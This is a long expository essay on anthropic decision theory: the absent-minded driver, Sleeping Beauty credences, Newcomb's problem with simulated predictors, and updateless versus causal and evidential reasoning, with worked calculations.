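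Selfish preferences raise a special difficulty, which Dai had explored in an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?* He considered three ways to design a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, such as feelings of pleasure. It could start with a fixed, detailed description of one individual and value what happens to that individual. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who had not observed the same thing.

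An agent that values its own perceptions would not want to stay that way. Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would like that copy to choose the two units, since both copies are her future selves. But the copy who chooses will feel only her own pleasure, so she will take the one unit. The egoist can foresee this and would change her values before the copying if she could. The agent that gradually stops caring about others has a similar conflict with its earlier self. Dai notes that both agents would refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging.

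An agent with a fixed description of one individual avoids the conflict, but Dai observes that people are not born with such descriptions in their brains. A reader suggested that we don't need one because each of us can point to herself, just as a number that marks a position in a file refers to different data on different computers. This explains how people can be selfish, but not how an egoist could avoid the conflict, because after the copying, each copy who thinks "me" points to a different person.

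It is also unclear what an egoist should do once she notices the problem. She could freeze her present values by defining herself with a fixed description, so that no later observation can change whom she cares about. Or she could decide that narrowing her concern was a mistake and return to her earlier values. Dai points out that if she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all.

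Some of this instability comes from updating rather than selfishness. One reply to Dai's 2023 post pointed out that values that don't refer to "me" are also unstable in an agent that updates. An altruist who has updated on the coin refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging, though before updating she would have wanted herself to pay. UDT removes the altruist's conflict by having her follow her original policy. It can't do the same for the egoist, because Dai's formula can't represent indexical values.

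Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism, replied that the problem lies with egoists, not with the theory. She thinks rationality always requires committing in advance to caring about your copies. She compares failing to do so to a familiar inconsistency about time. Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day take the £100 instead of waiting. The person's earlier and later selves disagree about what is valuable, as two copies may, and Kosoy argues that rational agents should settle both kinds of disagreement by negotiating with themselves. The agents in her theory can care only about their own observations, yet if several copies exist, they all value one another equally.

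Her proposal fits the egoist who is about to be copied, because the egoist has an obvious reason to make the commitment. It is less persuasive in the incubator, where nobody exists before the toss to commit to anything. Its copies would have to follow an agreement that none of them made, on the grounds that they would have made it. Kosoy also acknowledges that her theory currently leads to bizarre behaviour in anthropic situations. One could accept its consequences by holding that only the best-off copies of a person matter. She dislikes this option, and one of the alternatives she mentions might turn anthropic questions back into questions about preferences. Dai was not convinced that her approach had answered his questions, and still considered most of them wide open.

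Even if every copy agreed to value the others equally, they would not know what to pay for the coupon, because they could either add up their winnings or average them. Both methods treat the two copies after tails alike, so equal concern doesn't determine which method to use.

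## If the best plan is known, can a probability be read off it?

So far, we have used the best advance plan to test credences, but we might also use it to find them. If we know which plan is best, we can ask what an agent would have to believe during the experiment to keep following it. If only one credence would work, that would be a good argument that it is the right one. The coupon is too simple for this test because Beauty's decision at one awakening doesn't affect what she can gain at the other. An older puzzle from game theory is harder because the first decision determines whether the agent ever faces the second.

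### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he is so absent-minded that at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

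If he can only choose between always leaving and always driving on, he should drive on and accept the motel, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so this one is equally likely to be either. Leaving now would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now prefers to leave, even though he wants the same things he wanted in the bar and has learned nothing, since he knew he would reach an exit. But if he always leaves, he would have left at the first exit, so he must be at the first exit now and should drive on.

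He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose that at each exit he drives on with probability *p*. He then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He could carry out the plan by rolling a die at each exit and driving on unless it shows a five or a six.

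If the driver is a thirder, he sets his credences at an exit by counting visits. In 300 trips using the die, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so his credence that he is at the first is 3/5. If he also follows CDT, he considers only his choice at this exit and assumes that he will roll the die at the other one. Leaving is worth ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5. Driving on from the first exit would bring him to the second, where his expected payoff from rolling the die is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and driving on from the second gives him 1. Driving on is therefore worth ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1, which is also 8/5, so he is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

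A halfer assigns probabilities to whole trips, then divides each trip's probability equally among the exits it reaches. One trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two reach both, so his credence that this is the first exit is ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein define halfer beliefs as well, and say they have no firm view about which definition is right. With these beliefs, leaving is worth ⅓ × 4 = 4/3, and driving on is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/3. A halfer who follows CDT would therefore abandon the plan and drive on without rolling the die. In another example, Piccione and Rubinstein show that halfer beliefs also lead an agent to accept bets that lose money on average. That example has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty and appeared three years before Elga's paper.

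### What the driver thinks he controls

If we assume CDT, we can read a probability off the best plan. Let *a* be the driver's credence that he is at the first exit. Leaving is worth 4(1 − *a*) and driving on is worth 2*a* + (1 − *a*). Under the plan, he decides by rolling the die, which makes sense only if both options are worth the same, so *a* must be 3/5.

But a halfer who follows EDT also keeps to the plan. He assumes that whatever policy he chooses at this exit is his policy at both. Being at an exit doesn't change his probabilities for whole trips, because every trip includes at least one, so he values each policy at 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar, and chooses 2/3 again. A thirder who follows EDT makes the same kind of mistake as with the coupon. He gives extra credence to the longer trips, so his expected payoff becomes 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is greatest when *p* is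 about 0.53.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who can choose a new policy for this exit and any later one, but can't change what he has already done. If his credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5, he would want to drive on with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. He would keep to the original plan only if he were certain that he was at the first exit, and they call that certainty unreasonable. If he repeats this reasoning until his belief and his policy fit each other, he drives on with probability 4/9.

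| How the driver reasons | Probability of driving on | Expected payoff, as seen from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Halfer, EDT | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Halfer, CDT | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirder, EDT | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Thirder, new policy from here on | 4/9 | 1.19 |

So two agents can follow the best plan while one gives the first exit a credence of 3/5 and the other 2/3. Briggs found the same pattern in bets on the coin, where the payoffs simply add up, unlike in this problem. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes two natural alternatives to planning in advance. One pairs EDT with "double halving", which, like Bostrom's hybrid, keeps the credence in heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday. The other uses a general form of thirding.

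Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied to the puzzle in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They hold that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but that this involves no paradox or inconsistency. That is true of the thirder who thinks only about the exit in front of him. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit Aumann with helping to shape their own version of this solution, were less sure that it was the only reasonable way to think. They saw some appeal both in treating one's other choices as fixed and in expecting them to follow the present one, but considered neither valid in every case.

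### Why thirding fits the plan

The thirder's success is not a coincidence of the numbers 0, 4 and 1. Suppose the driver follows the best plan and considers raising his probability of driving on by a tiny amount, *e*, at every exit. At the first exit, driving on is worth 2 more than leaving, and he is there once per trip. At the second, it is worth 3 less, and he is there 2/3 of a time per trip on average. His expected payoff changes by about

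*e* × (1 × 2 − ⅔ × 3) = 0.

It has to be zero, because otherwise he could improve the plan by adjusting it slightly either way. (The calculation ignores trips on which the change affects him at both exits, whose probability, of order *e*², is negligible.) The thirder's credences, 3/5 and 2/5, are in the same ratio as the average numbers of visits, 1 and 2/3, so when he weighs the possible gain from driving on against the possible loss, he does the same sum and also gets zero.

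Generalised thirding extends this rule to any such problem. It sets an agent's credence in being in a given situation equal to the expected number of times she is in that situation, divided by the expected number of times she is in any situation she can't tell apart from it. In Sleeping Beauty this gives a credence of 1/3 in heads. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best advance plan is always compatible with CDT and generalised thirding, meaning that an agent who expects to follow the plan and considers changing only her present action never finds an action that looks better.

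These credences depend on the driver's plan. A driver who planned to toss a coin at each exit would reach the second exit on half of his trips, so his credence in being at the first would be 2/3 instead of 3/5. So he can't work out where he probably is before deciding what to do. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this breaks a rule of Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, which is that the possible states of the world must not depend on the agent's act.

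The thirder's expected payoff also rises for no apparent reason, from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. In their example, a car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. Before setting out, a passenger gives a probability of 1/2 to leaving at the first. If she later reaches a junction and reasons as a thirder, she has a credence of 2/3 that it is the first, and so a credence of only 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 that the car leaves the road there. Elga accepted the same kind of change in Beauty's credence about the coin.

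### Compatible does not mean recommended

The driver at the exit is indifferent between rolling the die and leaving at once, so his beliefs give him no reason to prefer rolling. But if he always chose to leave, he would take the first exit every time and get nothing. The theorem shows only that the best plan is what philosophers call ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no better option.

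Other policies can be ratifiable too. Cooper and colleagues restate a 2022 theorem by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that identifies all the policies compatible with CDT and generalised thirding. These are the policies that the agent can't improve, to first order, by shifting a little probability towards any one action. A mountaineer using this test would accept the summit of the highest peak, but also the top of any foothill and the bottom of a valley, because the ground is level there too.

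The game without a coin that Conitzer devised, in which a CDT agent presses Right at all three awakenings, shows how much the test lets through. Her choice seems to contradict the theorem, since always pressing Left pays twice as much. But if Beauty can choose at random, pressing Right with probability *q* at each awakening, always pressing Left is not the best plan either. With payoffs of $200, $300, nothing and $100 for zero, one, two and three presses of Right, her expected payoff is

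200(1 − *q*)³ + 900*q*(1 − *q*)² + 100*q*³

and it has its highest value, about $221, when *q* is about 0.15. This plan is ratifiable, as the theorem requires. So is always pressing Right. A third ratifiable policy has *q* at about 0.85 and pays about $79, which is the worst she can do. Her beliefs about the day are the same under all three, since she wakes three times whatever she does, and they give her no means of telling the best from the worst.

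In Conitzer's additive games, the expected payoff changes at a constant rate as Beauty shifts probability from one action to another. Any plan that small shifts can't improve is therefore a best plan, and a thirder who follows CDT always carries one out.

The theorem also depends on the agent being able to randomise. Without a die, the driver's best plan is to drive on every time, but he will want to abandon that plan when he reaches an exit. He would also want to abandon a plan of leaving every time. A thirder who follows CDT therefore has no ratifiable policy, although driving on every time is clearly better than leaving every time.

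### Newcomb's problem

In all these cases, the agent's choices affect one another through copies or lost memories. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the right self-locating beliefs could also lead a causal decision theorist to the best plan when someone else has predicted her choice.

They begin with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Unlike in the two-box puzzle that Schwarz discusses, only the box with the $1,000 is transparent, so the agent has to choose without seeing whether the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other. He did so only if he expected her to take that box alone. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because her choice can't affect what is already in them. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually get the $1,000,000. This is also the best advance plan.

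But perhaps the predictor makes his forecast by simulating her, in which case she can't be sure whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she gives each possibility equal credence, taking one box is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so even CDT recommends it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might reason this way even if the predictor runs no literal simulation. If she is certain that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself.

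With a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, the problem becomes Sleeping Beauty. Suppose he tosses a fair coin. After heads, he fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. An agent who takes one box finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4. Taking one box is still her best plan, with an expected payoff of $750,000 compared with $251,000 for taking both. Only the real agent decides after heads, but both she and the simulation decide after tails. A thirder gives each of the three decisions a credence of 1/3, so she is 1/3 confident that she is the simulation. A halfer splits her 1/2 credence in tails equally between the two decisions there, so she is 1/4 confident that she is the simulation.

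A thirder who follows CDT expects one-boxing to be better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. A halfer expects a difference of $249,250. Both take one box, as would anyone whose credence in being the simulation was above 1 in 1,001, so we can infer almost nothing about the probability from the plan. The two choose differently if the transparent box holds $400,000. The best plan is still to take one box, for an expected $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. The thirder weighs ⅓ × $1,000,000 against ⅔ × $400,000 and takes one box. The halfer weighs ¼ × $1,000,000 against ¾ × $400,000 and takes both. As with the driver, CDT needs thirder probabilities to recommend the best plan.

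The simulation will never spend any money itself, so the argument assumes that it cares how much the real agent gets. A simulation with purely selfish values would have no reason to leave a box behind. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using one utility function for the whole problem, so they settle a question about values before they address beliefs.

A causal decision theorist can also object to how Cooper and colleagues define the best plan, as the one that would be the best news. They note that this definition matters if the predictor relies on, say, the agent's genes. Nothing she commits to after she is born can then cause the predictor to fill the box, so a plan chosen for its effects would be to take both boxes. Someone who accepts that plan has no need for a belief in simulations that would lead her to abandon it.

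### More complicated predictors

To test how widely the method applies, Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor, or each similar agent, by a dependence function. This function gives the probability that the other party acts in a certain way, given the agent's own policy. For the predictor who is right 75% of the time, if the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability ¼ + *p*/2.

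One of their examples involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can testify against the other or keep silent. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if neither testifies, 2 if both do, 5 if only she does and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and helps Dorothea only if she keeps silent both times. If Dorothea keeps silent with probability *p*, she thinks that Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

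1/6 + 2*p*² − 4*p*³/3.

This curve is exactly what would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Theodora decides twice, so there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and by generalised thirding Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. Given that credence, the best plan, which is to keep silent with a probability of about 0.88, is ratifiable and has an expected payoff of about 2.19. But always testifying is also ratifiable, with an expected payoff of about 2.08, and so is keeping silent with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy.

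An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. In a second version of the story, a drug sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and Theodora's probability of silence on each occasion is √(0.8*p* + 0.1). No fixed number of simulations can reproduce this square root exactly. But if the dependence function is continuous (has no sudden jumps), we can approximate it as closely as we like by using more simulations, and the best plans for the approximate problems approach those for the original.

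If the function is also differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope at every point, the agent doesn't need simulations. Cooper and colleagues call their rule for this case "generalised generalised thirding". It multiplies the expected number of times each party acts by a weight for how strongly that party's behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. The agent's credences are proportional to the results. The rule also specifies what her action would amount to if she were each party. Every best plan is then compatible with CDT.

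These beliefs are not unique. In the second twin story, the best plan is always to keep silent. One set of beliefs that supports this plan has Dorothea 1/3 confident that she is herself and 2/3 that she is Theodora, while another has her 1/6 and 5/6 confident. The second set makes her more likely to be Theodora but gives her choice less influence on what Theodora does, and the two differences cancel. Cooper and colleagues note that every problem of this kind allows infinitely many such sets. Even with simulations, the predictor could always run an extra one and ignore it, which would raise the agent's credence in being a simulation without giving her any reason to act differently. Someone who knew the best plan and knew that Dorothea followed CDT still couldn't tell how confident she was of being Dorothea.

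### Plans that no belief supports

For some problems, there are no suitable beliefs. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent is given a bottle of wine. The day before she receives it, the predictor works out whether there is any chance that she will drink it, and if so, he poisons it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100. Her best plan is never to drink. But if she expects to follow that plan, she knows that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking it would gain her 1. If she is only part of the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So she should drink according to CDT, however small her credence in being the real agent.

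The proof requires two things of her beliefs. First, she must give some credence to being an exact copy of herself that really exists, and accept that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. Second, she must not believe she is in a situation that her own plan rules out. For example, she could keep to the plan by fearing that the wine is poisoned, but she would have to fear this while knowing that someone with her plan never gets poisoned wine.

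The trouble comes from the predictor's ability to distinguish a zero probability from a tiny one. Suppose instead that he runs a single simulation and poisons the wine if the simulation drinks. An agent who drinks with probability *p* then has an expected payoff of *p*(1 − *p*) − 100*p*² = *p* − 101*p*², so her best plan is to drink with probability 1/202. A thirder who gives equal credence to being the agent and being the simulation expects drinking to gain her 1 − 101*p* = 1/2 if she is the agent and to lose her 101*p* = 1/2 if she is the simulation. These cancel, so the plan is ratifiable. A defender of the approach could say that real predictors are more like this one because they work from limited evidence. A predictor who could read the agent's decision procedure directly would not have that limitation.

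Continuity is not enough if the agent and her simulation can't randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent who may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and her simulation can toss separate coins, she should choose a box at random, because she will pick the one with the money half the time. If they always do the same thing, any box she takes is empty, so her best plan is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, then $3 is in one of the boxes, and either box is worth $1.50 on average and costs $1. CDT again tells her to abandon the plan if she has any credence in being the real agent.

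Two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input are in this position, and Dai built updateless decision theory around such programs. His agent compares the three outputs it could give in both places, finds that taking a box loses $1, and leaves the boxes alone. It doesn't need to assign a probability to being the simulation, whereas a causal decision theorist would choose differently whatever reasonable probability they assigned.

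## What can beliefs do that bets cannot?

An updateless agent cannot use her decision theory to answer whether she is the simulation. Anthropic decision theory (ADT) likewise gives Beauty a price for the coupon, but she may still wonder how the coin landed when no coupon is for sale. Several writers think this is a real question, and that the betting arguments failed to settle it because bets are not suited to answering it.

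### Odds that differ from credences

Bradley and Leitgeb argue that betting odds and credences can differ when a bet is offered more often in one outcome than in another. This can happen without memory loss. Suppose a bookmaker offers you an even bet of £10 on heads, using an ordinary coin, but you know that his clerk will enter the bet twice if the coin lands tails. You would win £10 or lose £20, so you refuse, though you still think heads is as likely as tails. Hitchcock's bookmaker similarly comes to Beauty twice after tails and once after heads, so she could refuse his bets and still think heads is as likely as tails.

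This defends halfers against Hitchcock without supporting a credence of 1/2. A thirder's odds can also differ from her credence, as when she follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and pays 80p for a coupon she thinks has a two-thirds chance of paying out.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the self-indication assumption (SIA), the thirder's rule, in a series of essays that mostly set betting aside, because he thought the right bet depended on too many other things, including the agent's decision theory and how much she cares about her copies. He describes a halfer who wants $20 on heads to balance a $10 loss on tails, because on tails her copy loses $10 too. She can still leave her room expecting to see heads with the same confidence as after any other coin toss.

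*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) quotes Carlsmith's surprise that people would change their beliefs to make themselves bet a certain way, "instead of just, you know, betting that way". Carlsmith compares them to someone who wants to take only one of two transparent boxes. She should just take one, without first persuading herself that she can't see into it. Carlsmith likes updateless theories partly because they make such self-deception unnecessary, but he doesn't want to give up credences too.

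Armstrong could accept nearly all of this. Under his theory, a halfer can believe she is right about the coin and still buy at 67p. Carlsmith disagrees with Armstrong's further claim, made in 2011, that there is nothing for her to be right about.

### Updating at a loss

DiGiovanni defends the thirder who follows EDT, although Briggs's bets cost her £5 however the coin lands. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she commits to taking only the Sunday bet, because taking all of them means a sure loss. If she can't, she has already made the Sunday bet when she wakes, and she judges only the bet she is now offered. She thinks tails is likely and expects her other self to choose as she does, so she accepts. DiGiovanni sees no mistake here, because the thirder never had a chance to choose between whole plans, and the world where the coin fell the other way doesn't exist.

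Like Conitzer's determined halfer, DiGiovanni rejects the best advance plan as a standard. The drawback is that an agent who can't bind herself to that plan will lose £5 and can foresee the loss.

The post mainly argues against the view that a rule for forming beliefs is justified only if people who act on it do well as a result. Someone with this view might match her credence to her decision theory, as Cook does. She would be a thirder under causal decision theory (CDT) and become a halfer if she switched to EDT. A persuasive paper on Newcomb's problem could then raise her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, even though she would have learned nothing about the coin. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject in which beliefs about the world should depend on beliefs about how to act. ADT avoids the objection because it doesn't give Beauty a credence to adjust.

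Refusing to update can also lead to bad plans. In an example that DiGiovanni adapts from Carlsmith, ten people wait in separate cubicles while God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Suppose everyone in a red jacket may accept a bet that wins £5 on heads and loses £1 on tails. A selfish person who sees her red jacket but keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 expects to gain ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = £2. But before the toss, she had only a 1 in 20 chance of winning the £5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing the £1, so a plan to accept would cost her 25p on average. ADT correctly recommends refusing, without any updating, because all ten people existed before the toss and would have planned to refuse.

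In the discussion of DiGiovanni's post, Dai raised a different worry. Agents who foresee a conflict with their later selves will often rewrite themselves to stop updating. Agents who don't update may then do most of the thinking in the universe, and it would be strange if almost nobody used the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and that nobody has bound him. Dai answered that DiGiovanni could still choose to act as if his fifteen-year-old self had bound him. DiGiovanni said that this would correct a mistake only from the younger self's point of view.

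DiGiovanni finds that purely epistemic reasons don't single out one answer. Given that you exist in some world, and without further information, you are equally likely to be any of its observers. The answer then depends on how likely you were to exist there at all. If you were bound to exist wherever conditions allowed it, you get the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the halfer's rule. If your chance of existing grows with the number of observers, you get SIA. DiGiovanni finds SSA somewhat more compelling, while Carlsmith prefers SIA.

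### Expectation and evidence

Carlsmith's halfer has an expectation about the coin as she leaves her room, and she would have it even if she could not act on it. A decision theorist could reply that expecting something is a small bet, because a wrong guess brings an unpleasant surprise. Beauty would then have to decide whether two surprises after tails are twice as bad as one. Deciding that might help her avoid surprises, but it seems an odd way to work out what she is about to see.

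Scientists also need to know which theories their observations support. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) discusses Bostrom's problem of freak observers. In a large enough universe, every possible wrong reading will appear on some instrument. A reading is therefore evidence for a theory only if you take into account that you obtained it, and not just that somebody did.

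Suppose that the background radiation left over from the early universe is either even or lopsided, with probability 1/2 each. A million observers, otherwise alike, measure it with instruments that are wrong once in a thousand times. If it is lopsided, about 999,000 of them read "lopsided". If it is even, about 1,000 do. An observer with this reading may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the radiation is lopsided. If she adds up everyone's winnings, her expected gain from the policy of buying is

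½ × 999,000(1 − *x*) − ½ × 1,000*x*

so she pays up to 99.9p. She acts just as a good scientist would. But suppose she also holds Cook's preferred theory of belief, SSA with a minimal reference class. Somebody was almost certain to get her reading on either theory, so her credence that the radiation is lopsided is still 1/2. She will stake nearly a pound on a result that she says her measurement did nothing to support.

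The decision theorist can say that the 99.9p is all the confirmation anyone needs. But that price depends on whom the observer cares about, and few people think that the evidence from a telescope depends on that. If she averaged over everybody in the universe, she would still pay 99.9p, but if she averaged only over people with her exact reading, she would pay 50p, and measuring the radiation would be a waste of time.

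ADT also needs probabilities to start from. Beauty can assign the coin a probability of 1/2 because she knows about coins, but that knowledge relies on past observations and her memory of them. Cosmologists comparing theories of the universe have no such familiar chance to rely on. Carlsmith asks how an agent can work out what she would have planned from an earlier standpoint without having credences at that standpoint, and what she should do if forming those credences also raises anthropic questions. An updateless agent can avoid this regress by starting from a prior that depends on no observations, but then someone has to justify the prior.

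### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

If beliefs aim at truth, perhaps we can test Beauty's credence by how accurate it is instead of by how much money it earns. Kierland and Monton tried this in 2005, and Builes sets out the calculation in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). If Beauty's credence in heads is *h*, her error is (1 − *h*)² at an awakening after heads and *h*² at one after tails.

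If she adds up her errors over all her awakenings, her expected error is

½(1 − *h*)² + ½ × 2*h*²

which is smallest when *h* is 1/3. If she averages her errors within each experiment, it is

½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*²

which is smallest when *h* is 1/2.

| Credence in heads on waking | Expected error, added up | Expected error, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Both methods recommend 1/2 once Beauty knows it is Monday, so the averager is a "double halfer", like Bostrom. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Builes quotes, has found no argument for preferring either method, and thinks both measure something people would want to keep small.

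Builes tries to break the tie with time-slice rationality, the principle that what you should believe now doesn't depend on which past or future person is you. Suppose that after tails, the researchers wake a duplicate of Beauty on Tuesday instead of waking Beauty again. If she wants to minimize her own total error, she now has only one awakening to count, whichever way the coin lands. Her best credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, just because the Tuesday awakening belongs to someone else. Kierland and Monton accept this difference. Builes thinks personal identity shouldn't matter here, and concludes that Beauty should minimize her average error.

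But a thirder can also ignore personal identity, by adding up the errors of everyone in Beauty's situation, whether or not they are her. This gives 1/3 in both cases. Builes also argues that Beauty should care only about her present self's error, and that an average is her best estimate of it. But the average weights heads and tails at 1/2 each when she wakes, and a thirder rejects those weights. With weights of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, her present self's expected error is ⅓(1 − *h*)² + ⅔*h*², which is smallest when *h* = 1/3.

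To a decision theorist, accuracy is one more thing that agents may value, and Beauty must choose whether to add or average her accuracy scores across awakenings, just as she did with her winnings. Builes supports averaging by comparing it to average utilitarianism. The scoring argument therefore still depends on a question about values, although it replaces money with accuracy.

### Using every detail

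Other writers hold that ordinary probability theory settles the matter if Beauty uses all her evidence. Neal recommends conditioning on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories and perceptions, including the trivial ones, but not on the fact that this person is you.

No two real awakenings are quite the same. Beauty might notice an itch, or hear a particular pattern of rain on the window. Let *e* be the probability that any one awakening has exactly the details of her present one. After heads, the probability that such an awakening occurs is *e*. After tails there are two opportunities, so it is 1 − (1 − *e*)², or 2*e* − *e*². Her credence in heads is therefore

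*e* ÷ (*e* + 2*e* − *e*²) = 1/(3 − *e*).

Real experiences are so detailed that *e* is almost zero and the answer is 1/3. In general, Neal's method agrees with SIA as long as the universe is small enough that it is unlikely to contain two people with identical memories. The method doesn't need a reference class, which Neal considers an advantage because choosing one reflects "an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything". Armstrong treats this connection with ethics as the solution.

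The formula gives odd results when Beauty's experiences contain little detail. If the awakenings are exactly alike, as the puzzle stipulates, *e* is 1 and her credence in heads is 1/2. If a lamp shines red or green at each awakening, depending on a separate coin toss, and nothing else differs, *e* is 1/2 and her credence falls to 2/5 whichever colour she sees. She therefore knows before she opens her eyes that seeing the lamp will lower her credence in heads. Neal can answer that nobody is ever in a situation with so little detail, and he warns against trusting intuitions about fantastic cases.

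The lamp makes no difference to the best advance plan. When it is red, the expected number of purchases is 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so an agent who adds up her winnings still pays up to 67p. She would pay the same with no lamp, or with all the detail of a real morning. A decision theorist can therefore say that ADT gives the same answer in each case, while the answer from Neal's method depends on the itch.

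### Following the known chances

In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) derives Beauty's 1/3 credence in heads on waking from the rule that people should match their credences to known chances. His version of the rule applies when your evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world. Beauty's evidence does this on Sunday and again once she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads is 1/2 at both times. Her evidence doesn't do this when she wakes without knowing the day, because after tails she might be in either of two awakenings.

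Thomas then supposes that she learns she is either in H1 (heads and Monday) or in T2 (tails and Tuesday), which the researchers could tell her by saying that this is her last awakening. She would again have one possible position in each world, so her credence in heads should be 1/2, just as it should be if she learned that it was Monday. If she revises her beliefs by conditionalization, she must already have given H1 the same credence as T1 and the same credence as T2, so each is 1/3. Thomas reaches this result without the separate principle of indifference that Elga needed to show that T1 and T2 are equally likely.

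The same rule answers the Doomsday argument. Suppose you know that either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people will ever live, each with a 1/2 chance, and you then learn that you are the 70 billionth. You now know exactly who you are in each world, so your credence in early extinction should be 1/2. Before you knew your birth rank, you should therefore have favored the larger population by about a million to one. Thomas isn't troubled by this, because it would be very unusual not to know even roughly who or when you are.

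Halfers find it hard to match this. Lewis has to explain why the known chance guides Beauty on Sunday but not on Monday, when her evidence is so similar. A double halfer lets it guide her on both days but has to give up conditionalization, though most philosophers would amend that rule for self-locating beliefs anyway. Thomas's rule also has a limitation, which he acknowledges: it covers only known chances, so it doesn't apply to the Presumptuous Philosopher's choice between two theories of physics.

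Thomas derives a general formula for credences. In Beauty's case it gives the same calculation as generalised thirding, so a decision theorist can welcome it as a way for CDT agents to follow their best plans. But the formula can't replace Beauty's values. If she averages her winnings from both awakenings and uses Thomas's credence, she pays 67p, though her best plan was to pay no more than 50p.

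### Is waking up evidence?

Carlsmith's case against the halfers relies on an argument by Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius that Beauty learns something when she wakes. In their version of the experiment, she wakes on both days whatever happens, but hears a bell on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. Before the bell is due, she should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of 1/4. When no bell rings, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and the other three rise to 1/3 each. She is then in much the same position as the original Beauty. A halfer has to say that it matters whether she first spent a moment waiting for a bell or would have been asleep on Tuesday if the coin had landed heads.

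Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, makes a similar case with an outside visitor, and the argument reappears as a chapter of Walleghem's doctoral thesis, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026). Suppose that Beauty is awake for one hour at each awakening. Over the 48 hours of Monday and Tuesday, she is awake for 1/48 of the time after heads and 1/24 after tails. A visitor named Prince Probability, who doesn't know the day, opens the door to her laboratory. If he finds her awake, he should lower his credence in heads to

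(½ × 1/48) ÷ (½ × 1/48 + ½ × 1/24) = 1/3.

If the Prince finds Beauty asleep, his credence rises slightly, to about 0.505. None of this is controversial, because there is only one Prince and he has lost no memories. Beauty seems to learn nothing about the coin from his arrival, and the two can share everything they know. Walleghem concludes that she should agree with him, and that her credence was already 1/3 before he came in.

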